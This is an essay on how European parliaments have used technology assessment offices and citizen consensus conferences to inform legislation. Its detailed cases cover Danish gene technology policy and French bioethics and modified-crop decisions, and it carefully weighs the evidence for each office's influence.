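# How European parliaments have used technology assessment offices to legislate on new technology, and what this means for AI

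## What an assessment office does, and how its influence can be judged

Technology assessment is the study of what a technology may do to society, the economy, law and the environment, to inform decisions about it. Since the 1980s, several European parliaments have had permanent offices for this work, some inside the parliament and some outside it. The offices write reports and short briefings, hold hearings and workshops, and in some countries bring members of the public together to question experts. They belong to a network called European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA). EPTA's *Parliamentary Science Advice* includes recent work on subjects ranging from weight-loss drugs and data centres in space to AI agents.

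Members of parliament vote on technologies that few of them understand, and most of the people who do understand them work for ministries or companies. A member who wants to know whether a bill on genetic testing will work can ask the ministry that drafted it or the firms it would regulate, but both have a stake in the answer. The French parliament had this problem in the early 1980s, when it debated the national nuclear, space and cable programmes and concluded that it could not assess the government's decisions for itself.

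Better information solves only part of the problem. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, described the rest in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature can still steer a young technology easily, but nobody can foresee its effects with much confidence. Once the technology is in wide use, its effects are plain, but by then firms have invested in it, users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

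The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which an outside research institute runs for the parliament, faced the early half of the dilemma in 1994, when a committee asked it to look into "multimedia". The internet was just reaching the public, and TAB found neither a clearly defined technology nor a settled field of use. It could do little more than map possible applications and open questions, and the Bundestag then set up an inquiry committee instead of ordering a full assessment. The case comes from a book that the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute, published at the end of TAMI, a project in which many of Europe's assessment bodies compared their methods and effects. The TAMI participants also addressed the late half of the dilemma, saying that once firms have invested in an innovation, a study has little chance of reopening the question.

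The TAMI participants distinguished technology assessment from other kinds of practical problem-solving, such as engineering. An engineer plans a bridge, while an assessor asks whether anyone needs a bridge at that point on the river, what a ferry would do instead, and who would bear the costs of each. Facts alone cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on what people value. Many European offices therefore added meetings with interest groups and citizens to the older method of expert analysis.

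The older method began with the US Congress, which created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after a decade in which members had feared becoming a "rubber stamp" for the executive on science. OTA grew to 190 staff and an annual budget of more than $22 million, which made it ten to fifteen times as large as a typical European office (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, *Embracing Variety*, 2014). It closed in 1995. European parliaments adapted the idea, and the dates that follow come from EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The French parliament voted unanimously in 1983 to create OPECST, an office whose members are deputies and senators. The Dutch education ministry founded what is now the Rathenau Institute in 1986, and the European Parliament launched STOA, a panel of its own members with a secretariat, as a pilot in 1987. Germany's TAB opened in 1990.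 The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began as a charity outside Parliament, funded by learned societies, until both Houses took over its funding in 1992. Denmark had its Board of Technology from the mid-1980s, and Switzerland, Norway and Flanders followed between 1992 and 2000.

Germans began to debate an office in 1972 or 1973, but a resolution came only in 1989. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) attributes such delays, which lasted up to two decades, to disagreement between parties about who should gain influence from a new source of expertise. In Flanders, the head of the regional government feared that an office would slow down his plans for biotechnology.

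### Advising a parliament and advising a government

Governments have scientific advisers too, and usually many more of them than parliaments do. Around 2017, the UK government had 120 ministers and 29 whips, the members who organise the party's votes. They generally shared one party and manifesto, answered to one prime minister, and had a civil service of a little over 400,000 people, or about 2,700 for each minister or whip. Parliament had 650 members of the House of Commons and more than 800 of the House of Lords, whose political views varied widely. They were served by an impartial staff of a few thousand, perhaps two or three for each member of either house. In the early 2000s, POST had nine permanent staff, six of them science advisers, and about fifteen people in all, including visiting fellows and interns.

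Advising a government differs from advising a parliament. The government's several hundred science advisers each report to a particular post in its hierarchy. Ministers already have an aim, and their advisers tend to tell them which measures will work and which will not. In parliament, members who want to ban a technology and members who want to subsidise it must both be able to rely on the same briefing. They use it to write speeches, question ministers in committee and draft amendments. Advice to a legislature therefore usually sets out evidence and a range of options. The Swiss office may also make recommendations, but POST makes none.

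A parliamentary assessment office's influence is harder to measure than a government adviser's. The adviser often writes for one identifiable person who then decides, while a parliament decides by a vote of hundreds of people, most of whom never explain what, if anything, changed their minds.

### Five ways to organise an office

Scholars used to sort the European offices by their distance from parliament. Ganzevles and van Est asked more broadly who shapes an office's work, and considered four spheres: parliament, government, science and technology, and society (citizens, campaign groups and the media). They looked at nine points of contact, including the clients, funding, board, work programme, staff and review of drafts. At each point an office divided 100 per cent among the four spheres, and all nine points counted equally towards its overall profile. They found five of the fifteen possible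 combinations of spheres in use.

| Who shapes the office | Example | Who pays | Who does the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly parliament | OPECST, France | Parliament | Deputies and senators, with help from parliamentary officials |
| Parliament and science | TAB, Germany | Parliament | Researchers at an outside institute and their contractors |
| Parliament, science and society | Institute Society and Technology, Flanders (until 2012) | Mainly the Flemish Parliament | A small research staff, with citizens and interest groups taking part |
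| Science and government | Institute of Technology Assessment, Austria | Mostly the government | Scientists at the Academy of Sciences |
| All four | Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | The government, through the Royal Academy | Mostly the institute's own researchers |

The percentages are the offices' own estimates. The researchers checked them against detailed descriptions of eight offices and circulated the results for comment, but the equal weights are a debatable choice because they count reviewing a draft as much as funding the office. The boundaries between the models are also unclear. In 2012 STOA was listed under parliament and science, but two years later Ganzevles and colleagues placed it with OPECST under parliament alone. The Danish Board of Technology probably belonged in the last row of the table until 2012, when it became a private foundation and moved to the third.

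The exercise does clarify the word "independent". Writers had long applied it to the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices because these stand outside parliament. All three are funded by government, through a scientific body so that ministers cannot direct the work too closely. Ganzevles and colleagues call the label misleading because of this funding. An office that gains distance from its parliament usually comes to depend on someone else.

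### From topic to report

A study starts with the choice of a topic, and offices tend to receive more proposals than they can take on. TAB reported in EPTA's *Comparative Table* that members of the Bundestag proposed close to 70 subjects in one round, when it had room for 12. Members of parliament choose the topics at OPECST and TAB. STOA's panel chooses among requests from committees and individual members, and POST's board, which includes parliamentarians and outside scientists, chooses that office's topics. The office then picks a method depending on whether the facts are missing, the facts are known but the parties are in conflict, or a decision is so close that only a short briefing will arrive in time. Staff or contractors do the research, outside experts and sometimes interest groups comment on drafts, and the office delivers the result as a report, a briefing of a few pages, a committee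 session or a public event.

STOA's work on silicone breast implants went through all of these steps. Two self-help groups of women who had suffered ill effects petitioned the European Parliament for a ban, and its Petitions Committee asked STOA for a study. STOA hired four experts from the national school of public health in Madrid. They compiled a bibliography of some 1,300 entries from the medical literature, interviewed 30 patients, and collected information from surgeons, six manufacturers and twelve governments. Their report of June 2000 gave Parliament three options: leave the law alone, seek a ban, or allow the implants with better information for patients, closer tracking, quality control and more research. The experts preferred the third option and told the committee so at a meeting that petitioners and the European Commission also attended.

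Parliament passed a resolution along those lines in June 2001. The Commission followed in November with a policy paper that, according to the TAMI book, largely reflected the report. In February 2003 it issued a directive that moved breast implants into the strictest class of medical devices. This sequence suggests that the report had influence, but the same account calls the women's own campaign essential, and without that campaign there would have been no study. The dates alone therefore can't establish how much the four experts in Madrid contributed to the directive.

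### Three kinds of effect

The TAMI participants spent much of their project on how to judge an office's influence. They distinguished success, resonance and impact, which people tend to confuse. An office has *success* when its client is satisfied, or merely when the office survives. It has *resonance* when anybody visibly reacts, for instance when a newspaper mentions the report. It has *impact* only when it changes what people involved in the debate know, think or do. The participants divided impact into raising knowledge, forming opinions and starting action, and considered each for the scientific, social and policy sides of an issue. The resulting table has nine cells and lists 21 roles that a study might play.

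The examples call for some caution because they came from the group's own members, most of whom worked in or with assessment offices. The group's definition of influence is also generous, since it includes a change of mind by anyone in the public debate. For a parliament, it makes more sense to count only changes in what legislators know, think or do that someone can trace to the advice.

TAB's study of electronic commerce is an example of raising knowledge. TAB worked on it from 2000 to 2002, just after the dot-com boom, and concluded that online trade was growing much more slowly than people had expected and did not urgently need legislation. The Bundestag sent the report to eight committees and in September 2003 decided to take no further action on electronic commerce as a whole, leaving individual issues to work already in progress on copyright, consumer protection and privacy. A search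 for laws that came from this study would find none, although the members did roughly what TAB advised.

The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands influenced opinion on how to judge biotechnology. In 2002 the Dutch parliament asked the government for a single ethical framework to judge every use of the technology. Some of the bodies that would have to follow the framework doubted that it could work. The institute interviewed five members of parliament and twelve people from expert committees, campaign groups and companies, then brought the parties together in private. Most preferred to keep judging cases one by one and to add a regular analysis of wider trends. The institute wrote to parliament in October 2003, shortly before members debated the government's reply, and the letter played a large part in the debate. A state secretary proposed an analysis of trends every two years, but gave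 the task to the existing expert committees. The institute had wanted the public to take part, so its proposal was only partly adopted.

The clearest case of action concerns Sänger, a reusable spaceplane. The German government was funding research on it at the start of the 1990s, when a Bundestag committee asked TAB how the programme should continue. One of TAB's three options was to compare several kinds of reusable craft, work more with other countries and cut back on Sänger itself. The committee unanimously recommended that option in January 1993, and the full Bundestag approved it in March. When the committee's members for technology assessment asked about progress in December 1996, the government answered that it was restructuring the programme as parliament had decided and had reduced the work on Sänger. This account is TAB's own, but anyone can check the recommendation, the vote and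 the government's reply in the parliamentary record. The record can't show whether the government would have made the cuts without the study, and it might have, because the programme was very expensive and its future was already in doubt.

The TAMI participants expected most studies to raise knowledge and few to change law. An early conversation about how to frame the question can shift a member's view before the study is written, so the participants did not see the three effects as stages that follow one another after publication.

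### Why the trail is so faint

TAB and STOA both say they cannot prove what they achieve, and the first reason they give is that bills seldom name the reports behind them. The second is that members also hear from ministries, lobbyists, party colleagues, constituents and the press, and an assessment rarely contains an idea that none of them has mentioned. Members then bargain over the advice, taking what suits their interests and their coalition, and the result may no longer resemble the original. Earlier research summarised by the Europäische Akademie found that policymakers mostly used assessments to see a problem differently and hardly ever to guide a particular decision.

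Even frequent citation may not show how much influence an office's work had. In 2002 a joint committee of both Houses examined a draft bill on media and telecommunications in the UK, and POST and the Hansard Society, a body that promotes parliamentary democracy, ran an online forum for it. Of the 373 people who registered, 136 posted messages. The committee referred to the forum 22 times in its final report, and the government accepted 120 of the committee's 148 recommendations. But the committee had also received more than 200 written submissions and questioned witnesses in person, often on the same points. According to the TAMI book's description of the project, nobody can separate the forum's effect from that of the wider inquiry.

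So the offices measure what they can, such as downloads. POST has reported that its briefings, called POSTnotes, usually make up about a third of all downloads from Parliament's website. Downloads measure reach but don't show who the readers are. The Danish Board of Technology's 2002 report on open-source software in public administration received 50,000 downloads, and its main users were computing professionals and university students. The Board also credits the report with changing the government's computing strategy. That claim is far more interesting, but the download figure isn't evidence for or against it.

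Citations in debates and committee papers are more direct evidence that a report was used in parliament. The Rathenau Institute points out that parliamentary documents quote most of its projects. A citation proves that somebody in parliament, or an assistant, had access to the report, but not that the report changed anything, because members like to quote what supports them. For example, some Danish politicians could use the open-source report at once because they had already objected to the cost of the dominant commercial software. Citations also miss some influence, such as when a member quietly drops an amendment because of a report.

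Demand for new studies, another of TAB's indicators, shows that members value the service, but it is less clear why. The TAMI participants observed that when strong interests block each other, politicians can put off the decision by calling for further study.

The remaining method is to ask the members themselves. POST did so in 2009, and more than 80 per cent of a sample of 50 parliamentarians had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year. The two Houses then had about 1,400 members, so the sample covered fewer than 4 per cent of them. Had POST drawn the 50 at random, the true share would probably lie between 70 and 90 per cent. But politicians who agree to answer questions about a briefing service are more likely than their colleagues to read the briefings, which would make the figure too high. As a rough check, about 220 members of the Commons and 170 of the Lords, or a third of one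 House and a fifth of the other, had asked to receive every POSTnote, though others picked up copies in the parliamentary libraries. The survey makes it reasonable to believe that POSTnotes had regular readers in Parliament, but use is only a precondition of influence. One member praised the notes as impartial, clear and the right length, but this is little evidence that the notes affected any vote.

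STOA's survey of early 2014 has a different weakness. STOA surveyed the fifteen members who then sat on its own panel and a sample of the Parliament's staff. The members agreed strongly that they needed impartial scientific information and regarded STOA as a credible source of it. But these members chose STOA's topics and oversaw its work, so their approval is weak evidence of how a parliament of more than 750 members regarded it. Their criticisms are stronger evidence, because they had no obvious motive to exaggerate them. They thought STOA could improve the quality and format of its studies and needed to make itself better known among members outside the panel.

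## Denmark: citizen panels on gene technology, 1987 to 1995

Members of parliament often hear from experts and lobbyists, but seldom from ordinary voters who have spent a week studying a bill's subject. A law of June 1985 created the Danish Board of Technology under the education ministry, and the Board developed the consensus conference to let members hear from such voters. A panel of about fifteen lay citizens questions experts on a technology and then writes a joint statement on what should happen. The Board held its first conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and by 1995 it had held four more on biotechnology.

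### How a consensus conference works

The Board can choose a subject without asking Parliament. It then appoints a planning group of experts and people from interested organisations to keep the process balanced. These organisations may also send speakers, but their representatives may not join the lay panel. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which the Wilson Center in Washington published in 2010 to promote such methods in the United States, describes the panel as a random selection that reflects the make-up of the population. The selection is not entirely random, because taking part requires a week and people can decline the invitation.

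The panel first meets for two preparatory weekends. Its members read an introduction to the subject, discuss what matters to them and write questions for the experts. The 1993 and 1995 conferences each lasted four days. At the conference, experts answer the questions in public and the panel cross-examines them, then withdraws to write its statement. The experts have a short time to correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions. The panel presents the statement at a press conference, and the Board publishes it and sends it to members of Parliament, who have no duty to act on it.

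The Board could deliver its work to members of parliament more easily than most public bodies could. Its director, Lars Klüver, told Ganzevles and van Est that he believed it was the only governmental organisation in Denmark that could approach members without going through a minister. It kept this access until it lost its public grant in 2012.

A typical national conference in Europe cost about $290,000 for 16 participants, by the Wilson Center's estimate, while an OTA study cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. Participatory projects took two to twelve months, compared with about two years for an OTA report. They were faster partly because they relied on existing research; a panel can ask for new research but can't carry it out.

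The word "consensus" suggests more agreement than the method requires. The Board reasoned that even a divided legislature has to settle on one policy, so it is useful to know whether a mixed group of citizens can do the same. Danish panels still often listed points on which they could not agree. In 1993, Dutch organisers dropped the word "consensus", called their version a "public debate" and printed majority and minority opinions.

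### The 1986 law and the 1987 panel

Denmark had legislated on gene technology before any citizen panel met. In 1985 the interior ministry, Indenrigsministeriet, published *Genteknologi og sikkerhed* ("Gene technology and safety"), the report of its committee on gene splicing. The report covered uses, risks and ethical questions, and included a minority statement from the environment ministry on risk assessment. A bill followed in the 1985–86 session. At its first reading in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, one speaker said there was broad agreement on passing it and that everything depended on the word "approval". Anyone who wanted to use gene splicing in production or release altered organisms into nature would need approval.

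Parliament passed the law in the summer of 1986. According to *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, a news report in The Scientist at the time, it prohibited the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister allowed it "in special cases". The minister also had to approve the discharge of factory waste water containing such organisms, so biotechnology firms in effect had to meet the same criteria as heavy polluters. The first consensus conference did not influence the law, because it took place the following year. The members who passed the law had expert advice and, evidently, their own reasons for caution.

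The law did not regulate research, but Parliament could still influence it through funding. On 13 November 1986 the education minister, Bertel Haarder, asked Folketinget to approve a national research and development programme for biotechnology. The government's draft would have required coordination on public information and technology assessment with several bodies, of which the Board was only one. According to Folketinget's papers, a parliamentary committee rewrote that clause to set aside 3 million kroner for such work in 1987, put the Board in charge of the money and have it plan the information campaign with the national council for adult education.

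At the final reading on 21 May 1987, Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, told Folketinget that the programme should also support subjects that mattered to society but had no direct commercial interest. She welcomed its wording on ecological research, but accused the minister of inviting applications and letting the deadline pass before Folketinget had seen the proposal.

The lay panel took up gene technology in the same year. On the usual account, it advised against supporting gene technology on animals, and Parliament afterwards left such work out of the research programme. If this is right, citizens with no formal power helped decide what research the state would fund.

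The dates make this plausible but do not prove it. The Wilson Center's list of conferences gives only the year, not the month. A panel that reported before 21 May could have influenced the resolution itself. If it reported later, the exclusion of animal research must have come from a separate decision by Parliament or from whoever distributed the money. Some members may also have wanted to exclude animals anyway, since they had just passed a strict law on gene technology and were already pulling the programme away from purely commercial aims. In that case, the panel could have given them a good argument or made the exclusion easier to defend in public. The evidence is weaker than for the Sänger spaceplane, where the parliamentary record links the advice to the decision.

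### The later conferences

The citizen panel's statement from the 1989 conference on mapping the human genome differed sharply from expert advice. The Wilson Center compared it with a 1988 OTA report, whose summary called the division of resources between genome research and other biology "the core issue". The report discussed ethics in one chapter, 11 of its 218 pages, and the summary included none of that chapter's substance. The Danish panel opened its statement with social and ethical concerns and recalled the eugenics programmes of the 1930s. It supported basic research in genetics, but also wanted studies of how genes and environment interact. Fourteen of its fifteen members asked for a law against most screening of fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness or left-handedness.

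The comparison comes from an advocate of citizen panels, who acknowledged that it involved subjective judgement and that OTA's report had far more technical depth. It still shows that a panel can tell a legislature something an expert report leaves out. But the panel's request on fetal screening did not become law. The nearest measure came in 1996, seven years after the request, and addressed a different question. It restricted employers' use of information about their workers' health, including genetic risks.

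Parliament made a clearer decision after another 1989 conference, which was on food irradiation rather than biotechnology. It adopted a policy against irradiating food, except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it. Members could allow or forbid irradiation as a single process, but much of what the genome panel wanted, such as a wider public debate about what counts as normal, is hard to put in a bill.

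In November 1992 a panel considered "technological animals", the Board's term for animals altered by gene technology and related methods. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, praised the panel as open-minded, responsible and pragmatic, and said that such statements have "large political credibility". As the Board's director, he had an interest in saying so. On 23 May 1997 Parliament called on the government to ensure that animals were cloned only for research, but this decision should not be counted as a result of the conference. The science ministry, Ministeriet for Videnskab, Teknologi og Udvikling, explained in its *Notat om kloning af dyr* (2002) that Parliament was reacting to Dolly, the cloned sheep whose existence had become public that spring.

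The infertility conference had the best physical access to politicians, because its 13 panel members met in the parliament building from 29 October to 1 November 1993. Gakhal and Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Infertility*, an entry in a database of public participation, recorded that there was evidence of impact, including changes in knowledge and attitudes. But the entry's section on outcomes is blank, which leaves the claim without details to support it.

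Parliament passed a law on assisted reproduction in 1997, but the conference at most helped prepare for it. The health minister introduced a bill in February 1996, and at its first reading the Social Democrat Tove Lindbo Larsen told Folketinget that there had been extensive debate even before the bill appeared. The conference was one of many contributions to that debate. When a committee reported on a second bill in the 1996–97 session, its members had split into at least four minorities. The Socialist People's Party told Folketinget that nobody had a human right to children, that childlessness was not a disease and that fertilisation outside the body should stop. The Conservatives preferred to regulate some questions only if obvious problems arose. Parties that disagreed this deeply about the purpose of treatment were unlikely to change position because of a citizens' statement from three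 years earlier.

The September 1995 conference had the more specific task of evaluating gene therapy. Researchers had begun the first human trials in 1990 and expected to run more than 100 in 1995. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) said the Board wanted a lay evaluation that also considered whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. It also said the panel had contributed to "upcoming decisions" in Parliament and in research, but the Board wrote this within weeks of the conference, so it describes an intention. No decision on gene therapy is known to have followed from the panel's advice.

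A panel depends heavily on its witnesses. At that conference, for example, the experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, and referred to Danish practice. Lay people have to take such a statement largely on trust, and patent practice in one country is a poor guide to the position of a company that sells its therapy in several.

### Simon Joss's study of members and the public

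Comparing conferences with later laws misses any influence on what members of parliament knew or thought. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) therefore reported a postal survey of the Danish Parliament and in-depth interviews with some of its members. He included a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences, because the Board was also supposed to encourage public debate.

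The postal survey may have had the same bias as POST's survey of 2009, because members who liked the conferences may have been more willing to reply. Interviews let members explain how a panel's statement entered an argument inside the party or a committee, but people tend to overrate their own openness to evidence and may remember a conference as more important than it was. Joss was also a sympathetic observer. He had co-edited a 1995 book on consensus conferences, to which Klüver contributed.

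Joss nevertheless argued that citizen participation should help elected institutions assess technology and should not replace their own assessment. He also found that participation was more likely to be effective where it connected with a strong and articulate civil society. Denmark met that condition in 1987. The environmental group NOAH was following the gene technology law closely, and Parliament was paying for public information that the Board had to plan with adult-education associations. A panel elsewhere could follow the same procedure and have much less effect if no outside groups were waiting for its statement.

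Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, reported similar conditions from a European comparison of 16 participatory projects. Projects had the best chance of a response when interest groups had not yet taken firm positions, and when the organiser had a recognised advisory role and worked in a political culture that valued public involvement. The Danish Board was particularly strong on the second condition. The infertility conference shared that advantage, but the parties were already divided over values, which may explain why access to the parliament building was not enough.

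### Whom the panel speaks for

Unlike members of parliament, the fifteen people on a consensus panel were not elected and could not be removed by voters, so critics can fairly ask why their opinion should count for more than that of any other fifteen people. The genome panel voted fourteen to one. Even if its members had been a purely random sample, that result would be compatible with public support of anywhere from about 68 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The panel included only people willing to give up a week, and they had discussed the subject together for days, so their votes were not independent.

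The organisers reply that a panel is meant to show what a varied group of citizens thinks after hearing the evidence, which an ordinary poll can't do. It was never meant to work as a poll or a second parliament, and its advice binds nobody. The Wilson Center adds that members of Congress speak to lobbyists every day without fearing for their authority, so they have little reason to fear a group of well-informed citizens. This is a good answer to the charge that panels usurp power. The organisers' reply also means that it is never fair to quote a panel's statement as "the people have spoken", and that the statement carries only as much weight as its arguments.

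Selective use is a harder problem. Because the advice isn't binding, a member of parliament can quote a panel's support for basic research and ignore its request for a ban. Some critics also accuse governments of holding such events to win public acceptance for policies they have already chosen. Hennen, who works at the German institute that runs TAB, conceded that official promises of participation had gone well beyond the practice. He replied that many of the critical case studies concerned events with no clear assignment from a public body, and that citizen panels shouldn't be held to a higher standard than experts, whose advice politicians also mostly ignore. The comparison with experts is sound, but it does more to excuse the panels' weak influence than to answer the charge that governments misuse them. Publishing a panel's full statement offers some protection, since opponents and journalists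 can then see what a politician has left out.

Organisers can also steer a panel before it meets, through the question they set. A panel told to decide how to regulate modified crops will find it hard to ask whether farmers need them. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compared a Swiss meeting on electricity with the French citizens' conference of 1998 on modified crops, and concluded that how democratic such events are depends heavily on how organisers first frame the issue. In Denmark an independent board framed the issue, whereas in France OPECST organised the conference, and its members would later vote on the law.

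## France: members of parliament as authors on bioethics and modified crops

The members of parliament who write OPECST's reports also vote on the laws. The office has eighteen deputies from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, and eighteen senators, chosen in proportion to party strength. Members of parliament had drafted proposals for such an office in 1976, 1978 and 1981, but none reached a debate. Delvenne (2019), in *Analyse socio-institutionnelle de l'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST)*, attributes this to governments that controlled the timetable, preferred their own bills and guarded their power over nuclear policy. Some members also had doubts. In 1982 the Socialist deputy Robert Chapuis warned that the office might become a committee of experts claiming to act in Parliament's name.

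### How a member writes a report

OPECST studies only the subjects that parliament refers to it. A referral can come from a committee of either house or from either house's bureau, its governing board, which may act at the request of a party group, sixty deputies or forty senators. The office then appoints one or two of its members as rapporteurs, often a deputy and a senator from opposing parties. They volunteer for the work, and most are not specialists in the subject.

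A rapporteur gathers a steering group of experts, then spends about a hundred hours on hearings and two weeks on visits in France and abroad. The work takes six to fifteen months. The rapporteur decides how to use the experts' advice, writes the recommendations and signs the report. The other members then debate the report and vote on whether to release it.

Rapporteurs did not control the whole text at first. For its first report, on acid rain in 1985, the office compiled expert opinions in one very large volume and left the rapporteur only the questions and the conclusions. Other members found it unusable, and some of the experts turned out to have been trying to influence the decision. The office therefore put rapporteurs in charge of the whole text. Delvenne thinks this makes the reports easier for politicians to read. But the method is slow because rapporteurs keep all their other parliamentary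 duties, so the office can study only seven or eight subjects in depth each year.

### Bioethics: a review written into each law

France passed its first bioethics laws on 29 July 1994, including one on organ donation, assisted reproduction and prenatal diagnosis. At an OPECST hearing, the office's president said that its first report on bioethics had led to the 1994 law (*Audition publique sur le don d'organes et de gamètes*, 2025).

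Senator Franck Sérusclat presented the office's report on the life sciences and human rights in February 1992. When deputies debated the bills in the 1992–93 session, the record of the Assemblée nationale listed his report among several. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had produced a study in 1989, and a draft bill followed that year. Noëlle Lenoir had reported to the prime minister in 1991, and the Assembly had held its own inquiry. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires sociales* (Chérioux, 1994) records that Sérusclat was also a vice-president of the Senate committee that examined the law. That position gave him an opportunity to put his proposals into the text, but it doesn't show that he succeeded.

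The 1994 law gave OPECST a more secure role. Article 21 required the office to evaluate how the law was working before Parliament re-examined it, which was to happen within five years. This was the first time Parliament had used a law to give the office a task, and it has repeated the clause in each general revision since.

| Bioethics law | Clause requiring a review by OPECST | Review completed | Next general revision |
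|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | Article 21 | February 1999 | 2004 |
| August 2004 | Article 40 | November 2008 | 2011 |
| July 2011 | Article 47 | Autumn 2018 | 2021 |
| August 2021 | Article 41 | June 2026 | Planned for 2028 |

Members of parliament helped keep this arrangement. A committee of the Assemblée nationale added an article on revision and evaluation to the bill that became the 2004 law. The 2011 clause began as an amendment that the Senate passed unanimously.

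Alain Claeys, a deputy, and Claude Huriet, a senator who had been a vice-president of the Senate committee in 1994, wrote the first review, *Rapport sur l'application de la loi n° 94-654 du 29 juillet 1994*. They found that the state could barely check what fertility clinics did. The Paris health office had one full-time doctor's post for 45 sites. Inspectors lacked the training to verify the success rates clinics published, and Claeys and Huriet heard of only one prosecution since the law took effect. A professor who spoke for the sperm banks asked for an agency like Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects clinics.

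The two authors did not endorse that solution but told Parliament it had to study the matter carefully. On embryo research, they only set out the competing positions and wrote that going further would have exceeded their role. When a colleague asked for precise proposals, Claeys replied that the report was meant to lay out problems, not to choose between solutions.

Claeys then became rapporteur of the inquiry that prepared the Assembly for the revision. According to the Assemblée nationale, the inquiry's June 2001 report described an almost unanimous demand for an agency with real resources and called the British experience conclusive. The 2004 law created the Agence de la biomédecine, which now oversees transplants, assisted reproduction, genetics and embryo research. This is the clearest path from an OPECST review to a French bioethics law. Claeys, one of the review's authors, helped advance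 the idea of an agency but did not invent it. Practitioners wanted one, and the existing national commission had complained that it lacked the means to supervise clinics. The government also told the Assemblée nationale that it was preparing the revision from a Council of State report as well as OPECST's.

Claeys also wrote the 2008 review, *La loi bioéthique de demain*, this time with the deputy Jean-Sébastien Vialatte. It went further than the 1999 report. According to the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, Claeys and Vialatte suggested reconsidering the rule that unmarried couples must have lived together for two years before fertility treatment. They also accepted the transfer of a couple's embryo after the man's death under certain conditions. The 2011 law dropped the two-year rule but kept the ban on transfers after death.

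The 2011 law also let people donate organs to anyone with whom they had a close and stable bond, and allowed incompatible donor-patient pairs to exchange kidneys. Claeys and Huriet had examined the case for allowing more people to be living donors twelve years earlier, so the office had at least kept members aware of the question.

By 2018 the office had narrowed its role. OPECST's *Examen du rapport sur l'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2011-814* (2018), the record of the meeting on the third review, shows one of the office's vice-presidents praising the review for keeping to science and leaving "societal" questions alone. The most prominent change in the 2021 law, which opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples, concerned such a question. Parliament did not follow the review on a more technical matter, genetic tests that reveal a risk unrelated to the illness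 that prompted them. The review found no need to change the law on such findings, and held that doctors should normally pass on only what the test was ordered to find. The 2021 law allowed doctors to disclose these other findings to patients who consent.

The review of that law shows that regular evaluation can catch problems. *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026) found that women had made more than 60,000 requests to freeze their eggs for non-medical reasons since 2021, but clinics had treated only 18,000 women. France also carried out fewer than ten kidney exchanges a year, against about a hundred in Britain. The reviewers partly blamed a French rule that all the operations in a chain must take place within 24 hours, and recommended dropping it. They made 80 recommendations in all, according to OPECST's *Examen du rapport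 d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026). Their report was due by August 2025 and came almost eleven months late, but still well before the planned revision.

The office's role is weaker between reviews. The Agence de la biomédecine must by law keep Parliament informed through OPECST, but OPECST acknowledged that after a hearing in March 2018 it did not hold another with the agency until the 2023–24 session.

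### Modified crops: the citizens' conference of 1998

In 1992, Parliament considered a bill on the use and release of modified organisms, and Laffitte (1992) reported on it to the Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires culturelles*. The later dispute was about individual crops, which ministers approved under European rules.

In 1994 the company Ciba-Geigy applied in France for permission to sell Bt176, a maize that resists insects and a herbicide, across the European Union. France supported the application and in June 1996 was the only member state to vote for it, but the European Commission approved the maize anyway. In February 1997 the French government allowed the maize to be sold but banned its cultivation, and the chair of the government's expert committee resigned the next day. In a press release that November, a new government of Socialists and Greens lifted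 the ban and promised a public debate modelled on the Danish consensus conference.

For *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999), Marris and Joly interviewed officials involved in the conference and concluded that it gave ministers a legitimate reason to delay the further approvals that the Commission and the United States were pressing for. Ministers wanted the conference finished by July 1998, so the organisers had six months for work that usually took the Danish Board of Technology a year.

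The government had OPECST run the conference. The Socialist deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut, president of the office in 1998, was already preparing a report on modified crops and interviewed more than 200 people for it. He added the conference to his inquiry and kept tighter control over it than the Danish rules advised. His steering committee had seven researchers and no representatives of interest groups, and a market research firm recruited the panel. The panel could choose its witnesses only from people Le Déaut had already heard. Several environmental groups refused to take part.

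Even so, the citizens were hard to steer, and they interrupted experts who strayed from their questions. They heard 27 experts and presented their report on 22 June. The panel did not oppose modified crops in principle, but it wanted clear labelling, separate supply chains, a law on liability for later harm and more public research on ecological risks. It also wanted representatives of society to take part in regulation, and asked breeders to stop using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers. Some members favoured a moratorium until the state had met these conditions.

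Le Déaut submitted his own report eight days later, and OPECST adopted it unanimously. Like the panel, he wanted to allow modified crops with better risk assessment and consumer information, and he contradicted it on only two points. He would have banned one type of antibiotic marker and judged the other case by case. He also wanted any citizens' commission to be clearly separate from the government's expert committee, whereas the panel had asked for two sub-committees within it. Some observers doubted that the panel had influenced him much, since he had been hearing experts for months before it reported. But his report included the panel's statement in full, and he defended his own view where the two differed.

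On 30 July the government approved two more types of maize and suspended for two years crops such as oilseed rape, which can cross with wild plants. It promised labelling and a system for tracing modified products, and decided to judge antibiotic markers case by case. Ministers said they had based these decisions on OPECST's work, but Marris and Joly found the decisions essentially the same as the policy of November 1997. They thought the conference mainly strengthened a policy that some people in government had not yet accepted. A year later officials were still studying how to trace modified products, and there had been no major reform of the expert committee to let the public in. In June 1999 France called for, and in effect obtained, a halt to new approvals across the European Union, which went beyond anything Le Déaut had recommended.

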